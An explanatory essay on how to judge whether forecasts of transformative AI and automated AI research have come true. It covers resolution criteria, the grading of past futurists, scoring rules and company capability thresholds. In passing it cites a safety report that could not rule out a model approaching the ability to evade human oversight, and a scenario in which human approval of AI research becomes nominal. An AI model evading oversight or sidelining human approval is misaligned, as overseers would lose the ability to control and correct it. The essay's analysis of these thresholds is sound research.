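# How to tell whether predictions of AI-driven transformation have come true

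## What was predicted, and what would it mean for it to arrive?

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over the work of scientific research, starting with the development of AI itself, and expect inventions to come many times faster once that happens. Holden Karnofsky set out one of the most explicit versions of this prediction in 2021, in a series of blog posts on when such AI might appear. He was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

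Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* forecasts AI that can do essentially all the human work of research and invention, whether as one system or as many that together cover the work. He calls this PASTA, short for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". He wanted to avoid arguments over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI with at least human-level competence in every area. He thought narrower AI would be enough to be transformative, as long as it could do the science.

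Karnofsky expected so much from PASTA because of a feedback loop. Computers already help with innovation, but people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. PASTA systems could copy themselves and run at different speeds. If they also found better or cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, more ideas would lead to more systems, which would produce more ideas. Karnofsky left open whether this would lead to recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. In his view, it could be enough for PASTA systems to be as good as people at making more of them. He expected PASTA to emerge from many commercial systems rather than one deliberate project, with each system taking on more of the work until some set of them could do everything that had once needed a person. If he is right about that, there may be no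 launch date to record.

In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky put the chance of something "PASTA-like enough" to count as transformative at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a companion post on the burden of proof, he estimated at least a 50% chance that, if PASTA were developed, humans would soon stop being the main force in world events. The same post cites a more cautious Open Philanthropy analysis, which used as little detail about AI as possible and put the chance of AGI by the same three dates at 8%, 13% and 20%.

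These forecasts are probabilities, so if 2036 passes without PASTA, that doesn't prove the forecast of "more than 10%" wrong. A judge can still hope to settle whether PASTA arrived by the date, but needs a rule for deciding what counts as arrival.

### What it takes to settle a forecast

Someone in Britain who bets on a white Christmas may picture snow on the rooftops. According to the Met Office's *White Christmas and UK Christmas weather records*, the national weather service only requires an official observer or automated station to record a single snowflake falling at some point on 25 December. By that rule, 2023 was a white Christmas, although snow fell at 11% of stations and lay on the ground at none. Widespread lying snow, at more than 40% of stations, has occurred on only four Christmases since 1960.

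The snowflake rule is an example of resolution criteria, the written rules that define which observations make a forecast true or false, and by what date. An indicator is looser; it is an observable quantity that people take as evidence that the event has happened or is near. A hard frost on Christmas Eve is an indicator because it may make snow more likely, but it doesn't decide the bet.

Writing good criteria is harder than it looks. The *Question writing and submission guidelines* of Metaculus, a large forecasting platform, tell question writers to define every term, name a data source and plan for the case where that source stops publishing. They also recommend a test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, of imagining that the question is put to a clairvoyant who can see the whole future. If she still could not answer yes or no, the question is flawed.

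A forecasting question can fail in two ways, which Gil calls ambiguity and misalignment in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*. His example of ambiguity is a 2016 bet that by the end of 2021 a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. The two sides could not agree on what "regularly" or "restaurant" meant, so they needed an arbiter, who was still not certain of the verdict after giving it. A question is misaligned when its rule is clear but misses what people care about, as in the white-Christmas problem. Gil describes a betting contract on a North Korean missile launch that paid out as "no" although the launch took place, because the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which would not comment.

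### The definitions of transformative AI

By this standard Karnofsky's target is loose. In the 2021 posts, transformative AI is AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future", and the Industrial Revolution is his latest example of a change that large. His older wording made the comparison part of the definition. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution. He admitted that this left a great deal to judgment. So he added a longer definition, partly to help a person imagine how they might decide, at some later date, whether the thing existed. Any one of these would do:

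- AI that could perform all the functions of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that ultimately gets wide credit as the main driver of such a transition;
- AI that could do, unaided and at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of all wages;
- surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

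An assessor could test the jobs condition in the year the systems appeared, before any employer had bought one. Only historians can test the condition about scientists, years later, because it depends on which technology eventually gets the credit.

In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says that most readers of the short definition misunderstand how large a change it describes. He suspects that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is partly to blame, since that phrase usually refers to something far smaller. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. On those measures, the change that followed the Industrial Revolution is much larger than any caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. A footnote matters more than the chart for judging whether the prediction has come true. It explains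 that Open Philanthropy saw a decent chance that an impact on that scale would be more or less locked in by 2036, but did not necessarily expect it to have been felt by then. On that reading, a judge could see a fairly ordinary world in 2036 and still have to conclude that transformative AI had arrived.

In the forum discussion of Karnofsky's post, one reader objected that nobody could track a forecast built on such definitions. The reader pointed out that the world economy grew almost threefold between 1760 and 1840 and roughly thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, with computers involved in much of the later growth. If the Industrial Revolution is the benchmark, existing software could plausibly count as transformative already. The definition of PASTA also leaves open how large a speed-up the automation must bring, so science could pass from mostly to fully automated over many years, at growth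 rates much like today's. A threshold in economic growth would be more precise than the historical comparison, but the reader thought it would exclude slow transformations that worry people just as much.

Karnofsky accepted much of this. He replied that the concept was vague and that he would not simply hand it to superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. He still thought it pointed to something important that he had not seen anyone point to better. As for PASTA, he believed that some degree of automation would bring faster scientific progress than the world had ever seen, but he did not claim to have proved it. The reader then asked why he would put a year and a percentage on the idea if it was unsuitable for forecasts that someone can resolve.

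That is hard to avoid. A foundation can set priorities using a rough picture of a very large change, so Karnofsky's reply works for the use he had in mind. But it is little help to someone in 2060 who wants to know whether the event given a 50% chance has happened.

Scholars who like the term have had the same problem. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four published definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One refers to "radical changes" in welfare, wealth or power, with no way to tell which changes are radical. Another covers AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, which could include almost anything. The other two, including Karnofsky's, rely on a comparison with the Industrial Revolution but don't explain what counts as "comparable". Looser uses were also common. In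 2018, the White House was already describing AI as quickly transforming American life.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's remedy was to distinguish three levels of transformation. All three require practically irreversible change, but they differ in how broad and extreme it is. Narrowly transformative AI alters one domain, as nuclear weapons altered war. Transformative AI alters most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human progress and well-being, as the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions did, and this is the level Karnofsky means. The scheme clears up much of the confusion about how large a change is predicted. It helps less with deciding when the prediction has come true, because each level covers any AI with the *potential* for such change, so a system could qualify before any of the change had happened.

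### Trends in place of impressions

Karnofsky did not tie his forecast to visible signs because he was unsure that transformative AI would feel close before it came. He hoped to forecast it instead from underlying quantities, such as the growing size and cost of AI models. He compared this to heating a pot of water, which shows no bubbles after warming from 70° to 150° Fahrenheit but will boil at 212°. Similarly, in January 2020, COVID-19 cases were few and hospitals were not overflowing, but the growth in case counts was enough to warn people who extrapolated it.

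He put little trust in how impressive AI systems seem. A computer was playing superhuman chess in 1997, but telling photos of cats from photos of dogs was still hard enough in 2013 to be the subject of a programming contest. He had often seen AI researchers disagree about whether a new result was huge or minor. He wrote that a chart of "AI impressiveness" rising toward a line marked "transformative" would be useful, but he saw no way to define its vertical axis that experts would agree on.

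The water analogy is incomplete for someone judging after the fact, because we know the temperature at which water boils but not the model size or training cost at which AI could do all of research. Growth in model size and training cost is therefore an indicator, and can't show by itself that AI has reached that point. Impressions are also poor evidence that PASTA has arrived, if they were poor evidence that it was far away.

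### Five events under one name

Most predictions of this family assume roughly the same chain:

1. **AI does research tasks.** It writes code, summarises papers or designs an experiment, and people decide what to do with the results.
2. **AI takes over AI research.** AI systems do most or all of the work of developing AI. How much of the work they must do is itself in dispute.
3. **AI progress speeds up.** A year brings more improvement in AI than a year used to.
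4. **Inventions multiply.** New medicines, materials and machines arrive faster in fields far from AI. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses the phrase "a century in a decade", and its list of what the last century produced includes quantum theory and the structure of DNA.
5. **The economy and daily life change.**

PASTA does not fit any single link exactly. It covers all of science and technology, so it is broader than the automation of AI research. It is also a capability, whereas transformative AI is defined by its effects. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry draws the same distinction between AGI and transformative AI. A forecast of something "PASTA-like enough" to qualify as transformative therefore combines a claim about what AI can do with a claim about its effects.

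Each link is a separate event with its own date, and any of them can happen without the next. AI might do nine in ten research tasks while people still do the tenth, perhaps choosing what to work on, and so limit the speed of the whole process. AI systems might take over AI research entirely but work no faster than the staff they replaced, if experiments have to wait for computing power. AI could improve at twice the old rate while clinical trials take as long as ever. A wave of inventions can also leave the economy much the same for years. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone mention the productivity paradox, in which a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after many complementary innovations have been developed.

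A later event also doesn't prove that the earlier ones happened. AI progress can speed up because companies spend more on it. AI could also transform the world without an automated scientist through two of the three routes Karnofsky described in 2016, one through ordinary jobs and the other through surveillance or weapons.

Experts also give inconsistent dates for these events. Grace and colleagues published a survey of 352 AI researchers in 2017. Karnofsky reports that the median estimate was about 2061 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but about 2104 for the automation of AI research, which is one of those tasks. He took this as a sign that the respondents were not thinking very hard. It may also show how easily a change in wording leads people to predict a different event.

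An engineer might say the transition has arrived because AI systems now run her team's experiments, while a doctor might say it has arrived because new drugs reach his ward every month. They use the same words for events that could be ten years apart, and her evidence barely supports his claim. Metaculus's guidelines say that "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails the clairvoyant test, and suggest asking instead about the country's place in the GDP rankings, the dollar's status as a reserve currency and the size of the public debt. "Will AI transform the world?" fails the test too, and the obvious way to divide it is to ask a separate question about each link in the chain. Each question then needs its own rule and date, and in any given year the answer may be yes to some and no to others.

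## Why are old long-range forecasts so hard to judge?

People have long published forecasts that look ten or more years ahead, and many of the target dates have passed. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) tried to find out how accurate such forecasts had been. He concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from them and gave seven reasons, most of which also apply to predictions about AI.

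### Seven obstacles

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. In 1964, forecasters expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Another 1964 forecast was for "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and Muehlhauser asks whether a chess computer would qualify. Some old forecasts are specific enough to check easily. One from 1972 put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000, which can be compared with the measured level.

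Even a clearly worded forecast is hard to judge if nobody recorded the figures needed to check it. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources, but both had figures only for other years, so they partly had to guess. This risk grows with the length of the forecast, because a government may stop collecting the relevant figures before the forecast comes due.

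A grader also needs to know how sure the forecaster was. Someone who is right half the time has done well if she claimed 50% confidence, but not if she claimed 90%. Most old forecasts give no probability, and words used in place of numbers are easily misread. Muehlhauser repeats an example from Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, in which the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that a plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he meant odds of three to one against, but Kennedy took them to be much more encouraging.

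Old forecasts are also hard to judge because some were much easier to get right than others. A forecaster can build a good record by predicting things like the world's population still exceeding five billion in ten years. A fair test would compare each forecast with a baseline, such as an extension of the past trend, but such comparisons are often unavailable. Tetlock avoided this problem in the research for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* by giving experts a fixed set of answers to each question. With three answers, random guessing would be right a third of the time, so he could check whether the experts did better than that. Nobody can run the same check on an old forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, because it came with no list of alternatives.

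Many forecasters also had little reason to care about accuracy. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. If one group of forecasters was more accurate, the records rarely show whether it used a better method or had more skilled people. A randomised experiment could separate the two explanations, but very few studies were designed to do so.

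Muehlhauser's last reason is that even the better studies may have little relevance to long-range AI forecasts. Tetlock's research avoids most of the other problems, but his experts answered questions such as whether a party would keep its majority two elections later. Elections happen regularly, so a forecaster can start from how often majorities change hands. A forecaster can't do that for the automation of science, which has never happened. Most of the forecasts in Tetlock's 2005 results also looked ahead five years or less. Muehlhauser found that accuracy declined less on longer-term questions than he had expected, though people often cite the results as proof that expert accuracy falls toward chance after five years. On Tetlock's calibration measure, the experts' probabilities missed the real frequencies by about 15 percentage points on short-term questions and 16 on longer ones.

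Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of old long-range forecasts, but its graders mistakenly treated every forecast as a claim about when something would *first* happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had them in 1972, so the graders marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. A 1978 forecast was that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would be in registered employment in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the graders marked this forecast wrong too because the figure had already reached 55% in 1985. Under the same rule, someone who predicted that AI would be writing most software in 2030 could fail if AI was already doing so in 2026.

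### Grading the futurists

Some people have graded old predictions anyway. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, organised volunteers to grade both sets.

The first grading, *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements. Volunteers marked each one as true, weakly true, weakly false, false or undecided. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, each grading the statements in a separate random order. They marked 42% as true or weakly true and 46% as false or weakly false. A second group of volunteers, from a website named Youtopia, was much harsher, marking 30% as true or weakly true and 57% as false or weakly false. Kurzweil himself counted 127 of 147 predictions as right, or 86%.

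Some of the disagreement comes from deciding what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. Armstrong's list treated this as two statements. One grader marked the first false and the second true, then asked in the discussion why they were separate. Splitting the prediction gave Kurzweil half the marks, even though the two statements describe a single future that didn't arrive.

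Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 graders. Slashdot, a technology news site, gave the results as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Those are shares of the 3,078 individual grades, not of predictions. Armstrong also published the average grade for each statement in a table, *Kurzweil’s predictions’ individual scores*. Only three of the 105 statements averaged closer to "true" than to "weakly true".

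The graders' marks for a typical statement had a standard deviation of about one step on the five-point scale. The graders all agreed that phone calls in 2019 did not routinely include projected three-dimensional images. They disagreed most about whether computing was so widespread that a student's lack of a computer was "rarely an issue". Armstrong suspected they had different ideas of what "rarely" meant.

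Kurzweil is famous for bold predictions. In 2022 Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, looked for people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous by being right about it. He chose the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade their non-fiction. Arb searched 475 files, about a third of what the three had written outside fiction, and hired contractors to help score the predictions. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

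| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, as a share of right and wrong | Right, as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky used the more generous percentages and thought the record looked fine overall. Asimov impressed him most. In 1964 he predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did badly, with one hit among the 17 difficult predictions that Arb could mark right or wrong. Karnofsky argued that the forecasters of transformative AI had worked far harder than three novelists making casual guesses. He thought their forecasts would be worth taking seriously even if they were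 only as good as Asimov's.

The reply is that Karnofsky's hit rates are too high because he leaves near misses out of the total instead of counting them as misses. This matters most for predictions purely about technology, which he considered the most relevant kind. Asimov gets 73% of those right on Karnofsky's count but 48% if the ambiguous ones stay in. Most of the predictions also had no clear date, so Arb usually filled one in from the average for the same author. A prediction without a date can hardly fail by being late, so a hit rate for such predictions can't be applied to a forecast of PASTA by 2036. Extra work doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because a long report with a detailed model can still depend on one guessed number.

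Karnofsky admits that there is no clear standard for a "fine" record and that others could read the same data differently. The reply seems right about dates and precision. That leaves a more modest claim, that thoughtful people have sometimes named real technologies decades in advance. This is a reason to listen to such people, but it doesn't support any particular probability.

The grades were open to dispute. Heinlein predicted that a continent-wide radar network with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, and Arb first marked this as right. In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, a reader objected that no central computer flies today's planes. Arb's data collector agreed and changed the grade to ambiguous, but the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss. It had now received all three possible grades, although nobody disputed how air traffic control works.

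### The clairvoyance test

Forecasters would have avoided many of these disputes if they had first applied the clairvoyant test in Metaculus's guidelines. A question fails this test if an imaginary clairvoyant, who can see the future but can't read the forecaster's mind, would have to ask what it means.

Suppose someone tells her, "AI will transform science by 2036." She knows every experiment that anyone will run by then, every paper and every new drug. She still has to ask several things:

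- Is one transformed field enough, or does it have to be most of science?
- Does "transform" refer to how scientists work, or to how much they discover?
- Must AI systems do the research themselves, or does it count if scientists use them as tools?
- Does the change have to be visible by 2036, or is it enough that nothing could stop it by then?

Depending on the replies, she could truthfully say yes or no about the same 2036.

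One question that could pass the test is whether more than half of the research articles published in *Nature* in 2036 will state that an AI system designed at least one of the experiments. Answering it only requires counting. But the answer could be yes even if science moves no faster than it does now, or no because the journal never asked for such statements. The test removes ambiguity but not misalignment, the white-Christmas problem.

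Some forecasts are hard to judge even when every word is clear. The answer to "Will science in 2036 be moving faster because of AI?" depends on how fast science would have moved without AI. Nobody can observe that, so it will be difficult to work out how much of a speed-up is due to AI, however many facts we have about 2036.

Open Philanthropy's copy of the review describes naming a judge as a way to make a vague question answerable. A Metaculus question asked whether two groups working on "low-energy nuclear reactions" would produce "fairly convincing evidence" for their technology by the end of 2018. It named two people to decide and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed. The clairvoyant can answer this question because she knows what the judges will decide. But the forecaster has to predict the judges as well as the physics, and must allow for the chance that a judge is unable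 or unwilling to give a verdict. That risk is small over a couple of years but serious for a forecast about 2060.

### How little one outcome shows

Even a perfectly clear question, with a verdict that everyone accepts, says little about whether a probability was a good one. The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score. It takes the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. Lower is better. For a forecast of 10%:

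- if the event happens, the penalty is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81;
- if it doesn't, the penalty is (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01.

If the event happens, a forecaster who said 10% gets a penalty of 0.81, much worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster who said 50% gets either way. But the first forecaster did say this would happen one time in ten. If she is right about the odds, her average penalty over many such forecasts is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, far better than 0.25. Exaggerating in either direction would raise her average penalty, to 0.13 if she said 30% and 0.10 if she said 0%. Statisticians call this kind of scoring method a proper scoring rule, because forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. However, the scores are informative only when averaged over many forecasts, and the automation of science can happen only once.

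Another approach is to ask how strongly the outcome favours one forecaster over the other. The 50% forecaster gave the event five times the probability that the 10% forecaster did, so if it happens, the outcome favours her by 5 to 1. That is some evidence, but far from proof. Someone who gave odds of 10 to 1 beforehand that she was the less reliable of the two should still give odds of 2 to 1. If the event doesn't happen, the evidence is weaker, favouring the 10% forecaster by 0.9 to 0.5, or 1.8 to 1.

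The real forecasts are even harder to tell apart. Karnofsky gave PASTA a chance of more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. The more cautious Open Philanthropy analysis gave AGI 8% and 13% by the same dates. Suppose that both forecasts were about the same event, and that "more than 10%" means 10%. Arrival by 2036 would favour Karnofsky's forecast by only 1.25 to 1, and non-arrival would favour the cautious analysis by only 92 to 90. The 2060 date is a better test, because arrival by then would favour Karnofsky's forecast by almost 4 to 1 and non-arrival would favour the cautious analysis by about 1.7 to 1.

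More questions would help. Three events that each favour the same forecaster by 5 to 1 together favour her by 125 to 1, but only if the events are independent. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one commenter pointed out that a single belief in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, could be turned into predictions about laptops, supercomputers and much else, most of which would come true or fail together. A dated scenario such as AI 2027, a detailed story published in 2025 about the next few years of AI, offers many claims to check along the way, but they share assumptions too.

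### Excuses and corrections

Forecasters also influence how people judge them. For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock asked some of his experts in advance how likely various outcomes were if their own view of a country was right, and how likely if a rival view was. Their answers committed them to a ratio like the 5 to 1 above. When the outcome went against them, many changed their minds much less than their own estimates implied, and Tetlock heard the same explanations repeatedly.

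Some experts whose forecasts failed said they had been almost right. Those who had expected the Communist Party to keep control of the Soviet Union could point to the attempted coup of August 1991, which they thought had nearly succeeded. Others said only the timing was off, and the event was still coming. Some said the conditions for their forecast had never been met, or that an outside shock had upset a sound prediction. Others defended the error, saying it is better to overestimate some dangers than to underestimate them. And some blamed chance, saying that unlikely things sometimes happen.

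A forecaster's defence of a prediction that seems to have failed can be true, but it deserves more credit if she stated the relevant condition or margin before the outcome was known. Suppose she predicted that "AI will automate AI research by 2028 unless governments restrict it". If governments do restrict it, a judge should set the forecast aside rather than mark it wrong. But if she first mentions governments in 2029, she is asking to be judged on a different forecast from the one she made. Similarly, "I only said 10%" is a complete answer if she published that figure beforehand, particularly if about one in ten of the other events she gave a 10% chance has happened.

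A forecaster can reasonably claim to have been "almost right" when the size of the miss can be measured. If the threshold was half of all research tasks and AI systems did 48%, the forecaster knew something, although she still loses the bet. The claim is weaker when it depends on what would have happened if a few people had acted differently, since nobody can check that. A forecaster who makes this claim should also be ready to call her narrow successes "almost wrong". The defence that a mistake was useful may justify having prepared for the danger, but it doesn't make the forecast any more accurate.

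The defence that a forecast was wrong only about timing matters most for AI, and it is sometimes fair. *Futurism's Track Record* reports its writer's impression, after reading many old technology predictions, that futurists were far better at predicting what would become possible than when. If that is right, many honest forecasts will come true late. A two-year delay on a forecast made 15 years ahead is a small error for someone who wanted to know whether the technology was possible, but it could matter a great deal to someone who had to prepare for it. And if a forecaster postpones the date every time it approaches, the forecast can never be proved wrong.

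One way to test the defence that a forecast was right but early is to give the forecast a new date. After the second grading of Kurzweil's predictions, some readers suggested that they were right but early. Armstrong proposed grading the 2019 set again in 2029, in case Kurzweil had been ten years too optimistic, and in 2039, in case he had expected everything to happen twice as fast as it did. Armstrong also noted that most of the predictions would stay true once they came true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise with time as long as technology keeps advancing, even if he had no special insight into its pace.

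## What would count as AI research having been automated?

A forecaster who says that AI will automate AI research can prevent some of these excuses by naming a threshold in advance. AI companies and forecasters have published several thresholds, but they describe quite different events, so AI could meet one while still being far from meeting another.

### Capability, practice and effect

Some thresholds concern capability, meaning what an AI system could do if people let it. Others concern practice, meaning what AI systems actually do inside a company, and others concern effect, meaning what changes as a result, such as how fast AI improves. Meeting one kind of threshold doesn't guarantee meeting the next. For example, a hotel lift may be able to run without an attendant while the hotel still employs one, and if the hotel later dismisses him, guests may not get upstairs any sooner.

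Capability, practice and effect also require different evidence. To establish a capability, someone has to give the system the work and see whether it succeeds, which can happen before any company relies on it. Evidence of practice comes mostly from a company's own records of who or what wrote the code, chose the experiments and interpreted the results. An effect is the hardest to establish, because it requires estimating what would have happened without AI.

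### The thresholds, from least to most demanding

This order is rough, since there is no common scale for a capability and an effect.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, sets one of the lowest thresholds. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its impact is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The threshold depends on how much the model helps researchers, who remain in charge throughout. A trial could test it by having researchers do similar projects with and without the model, although someone would still have to estimate how much a good human assistant would have added.

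The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has a milestone called the automated coder, meaning AI that could do all the coding at a company developing advanced AI, in place of its human programmers. In the scenario, as co-author Eli Lifland describes it in episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, AI comes close to fully automating coding in early 2027, then automates the rest of AI research, and within about a year becomes much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. The automated coder is a capability, so a company could test for it by stopping its programmers from touching the code for a few months and seeing whether its projects suffered. The share of code that AI writes is weaker evidence, since people may still decide what the code should do and fix it when it fails.

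Experts disagree about how close automating coding is to automating AI research. In *Import AI 455* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thought that AI could already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it, but he did not know how much of AI research it could do. In his account, the field mostly advances when people take a system that works, make it bigger and fix what breaks, which is mostly engineering. Occasionally someone has an idea that changes the field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Clark did not think AI could yet produce ideas of that kind. If he is right that they are rarely needed, an AI that could automate coding could already do most of a researcher's work.

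Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets two critical capability levels (CCLs) for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level once people have used it to speed up AI development, resulting in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". Although it is called a capability level, it depends on how people use the model and what results. Google doesn't give a number for "substantially" or specify whether the progress has to be its own or the whole field's. Anyone judging whether the level has been reached would need a measure of progress, a historical rate to compare it with, and reason to think that AI caused the difference. Google also expects any acceleration to come from models built into a company's workflows, rather than from a model alone, so the same model could reach the level at one company but not at another.

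Google's automation level depends on what a model can do. The model must be able to "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at roughly the same total cost. "Any" could mean at least one team or every team. The difference matters because an AI system might replace a team that cleans training data long before it could replace one that invents new kinds of model. The stricter reading, every team, seems more likely. Google recommends tighter security for this level than for acceleration because someone with such a model could quickly reach much more powerful AI, which would hardly be a concern with a tool for cleaning data. The cost condition is clearer, and rules out a system that does a team's work for ten times its budget.

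Google may use information about its own research, as well as formal tests, to decide whether a model has reached either level. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than it does. This is sensible, because a company's own experience is probably better evidence than a benchmark, but outsiders can't easily check it. Frontier Risk's outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

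Google published its assessment of its Gemini 4 Argon model in October 2026. The model card lists both AI research levels as "CCL not reached", according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) similarly found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, and found that AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Google was less sure about other dangers. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, quotes a list of thresholds that Google could not rule out the model approaching. The list covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and evading human oversight, but not AI research.

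The AI Futures Project's next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say this milestone is reached, roughly, when a company would rather dismiss every human researcher and rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They all expect this to happen in 2027 if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown.

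This is a demanding test of capability, but a company whose AI passed it could still have good reasons to keep its researchers. The company must choose between keeping only its AI and keeping only its people, so the test leaves out the mixed team that companies actually have. AI might also pass without matching people at everything, since a very large number of fast AI researchers with mediocre judgment could get more done than a few hundred brilliant people. No company is likely to actually make this choice, so a judge would have to rely on smaller contests in which an AI team and a human team work on the same problem with the same computing power. Those contests would still be a little artificial, because people who have worked with AI for years may be out of practice without it.

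OpenAI's "Critical" level includes both kinds of threshold. Under the April 2025 version, a company reaches it if it has an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist, or if AI brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls the agent the leading indicator and the speed the lagging one. Because either is enough, a company could reach the level through capability before AI had any effect on the speed of progress.

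### A successor built without people

Clark's threshold allows the least human involvement. In May 2026 he put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" at 60% or more by the end of 2028, and said he would give 30% for 2027. But he described the event in several ways. At the start of his essay, it is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end, it is a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) that is "able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". Both descriptions are of a capability, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the prediction as a 60%+ chance of a model "fully training its successor", which requires the training to actually happen.

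These differences could decide a bet. Training is only part of building a model, because someone also has to collect the data, choose the design and decide whether the result is good enough. A prediction that a model "could plausibly" produce a successor is also much easier to satisfy than a prediction that it will. Clark does not say how good the successor has to be, so a model that trained a slightly worse version of itself might count.

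The best evidence would be a complete record of one successful attempt, showing that nobody stepped in between the first instruction and the finished model. Clark expected a proof of concept with a smaller model to come first, since frontier models cost far more and take many people to make. That would not satisfy his wording about frontier models. He also cites PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents try to improve small, publicly available language models with further training. In April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, while the versions human researchers had made scored 51%. These scores are useful evidence about one stage of the work, but little evidence of whether AI could manage the whole process at the frontier.

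If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2028, Clark expects to conclude that current methods have a fundamental deficiency and that people will have to invent something new. Forecasters often avoid this kind of commitment, and making it will make it harder for him to say later that only the timing was off.

### Six hard cases

In a safety report on an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google explained that it has separate levels for acceleration and automation because either could raise some of the risks without the other, although the two would probably appear together. A threshold is most useful if we can still tell whether it has been met when one occurs without the other. The table applies four of the thresholds to five such cases. It treats Clark's threshold as a test of capability and, for any threshold that mentions Google, assumes that the company in each case is Google.

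| | Automation level | Superhuman AI researcher | Able to build a successor | Acceleration level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only approve work and set priorities | Depends whether AI needs them | Depends whether AI needs them | Depends whether AI needs them | Depends on speed |
| AI does all the tasks of 2020, but people do essential new ones | No | Unclear | No | Depends on speed |
| The company holds a capable system back for safety | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
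| AI does all the research, but no faster | Yes, if the cost is similar | Unclear | Yes | No |
| AI doubles the rate of progress, but still needs people | No | Probably not | No | Yes, if a doubling is "substantial" |

The sixth case, in which a company automates its research in secret, doesn't change any of these answers. It only changes who knows them.

AI systems might design, run and write up every experiment while people only set priorities and approve the larger ones. Whether that meets a capability threshold depends on how well the research would go without those people. A manager who approves a thousand proposals without changing any may be adding nothing. But if she rejects half of them, and those would have wasted months of computing time, she is still doing an important part of the research. Counting rejections can't settle the matter, because a manager who never rejects anything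 may simply not be paying attention. A better test is to let some projects run without approval and compare the results. In the pessimistic ending of AI 2027, as Lifland describes it on AXRP, people may technically be supposed to approve things but have little real power. Their approval would not then show that people still controlled the research.

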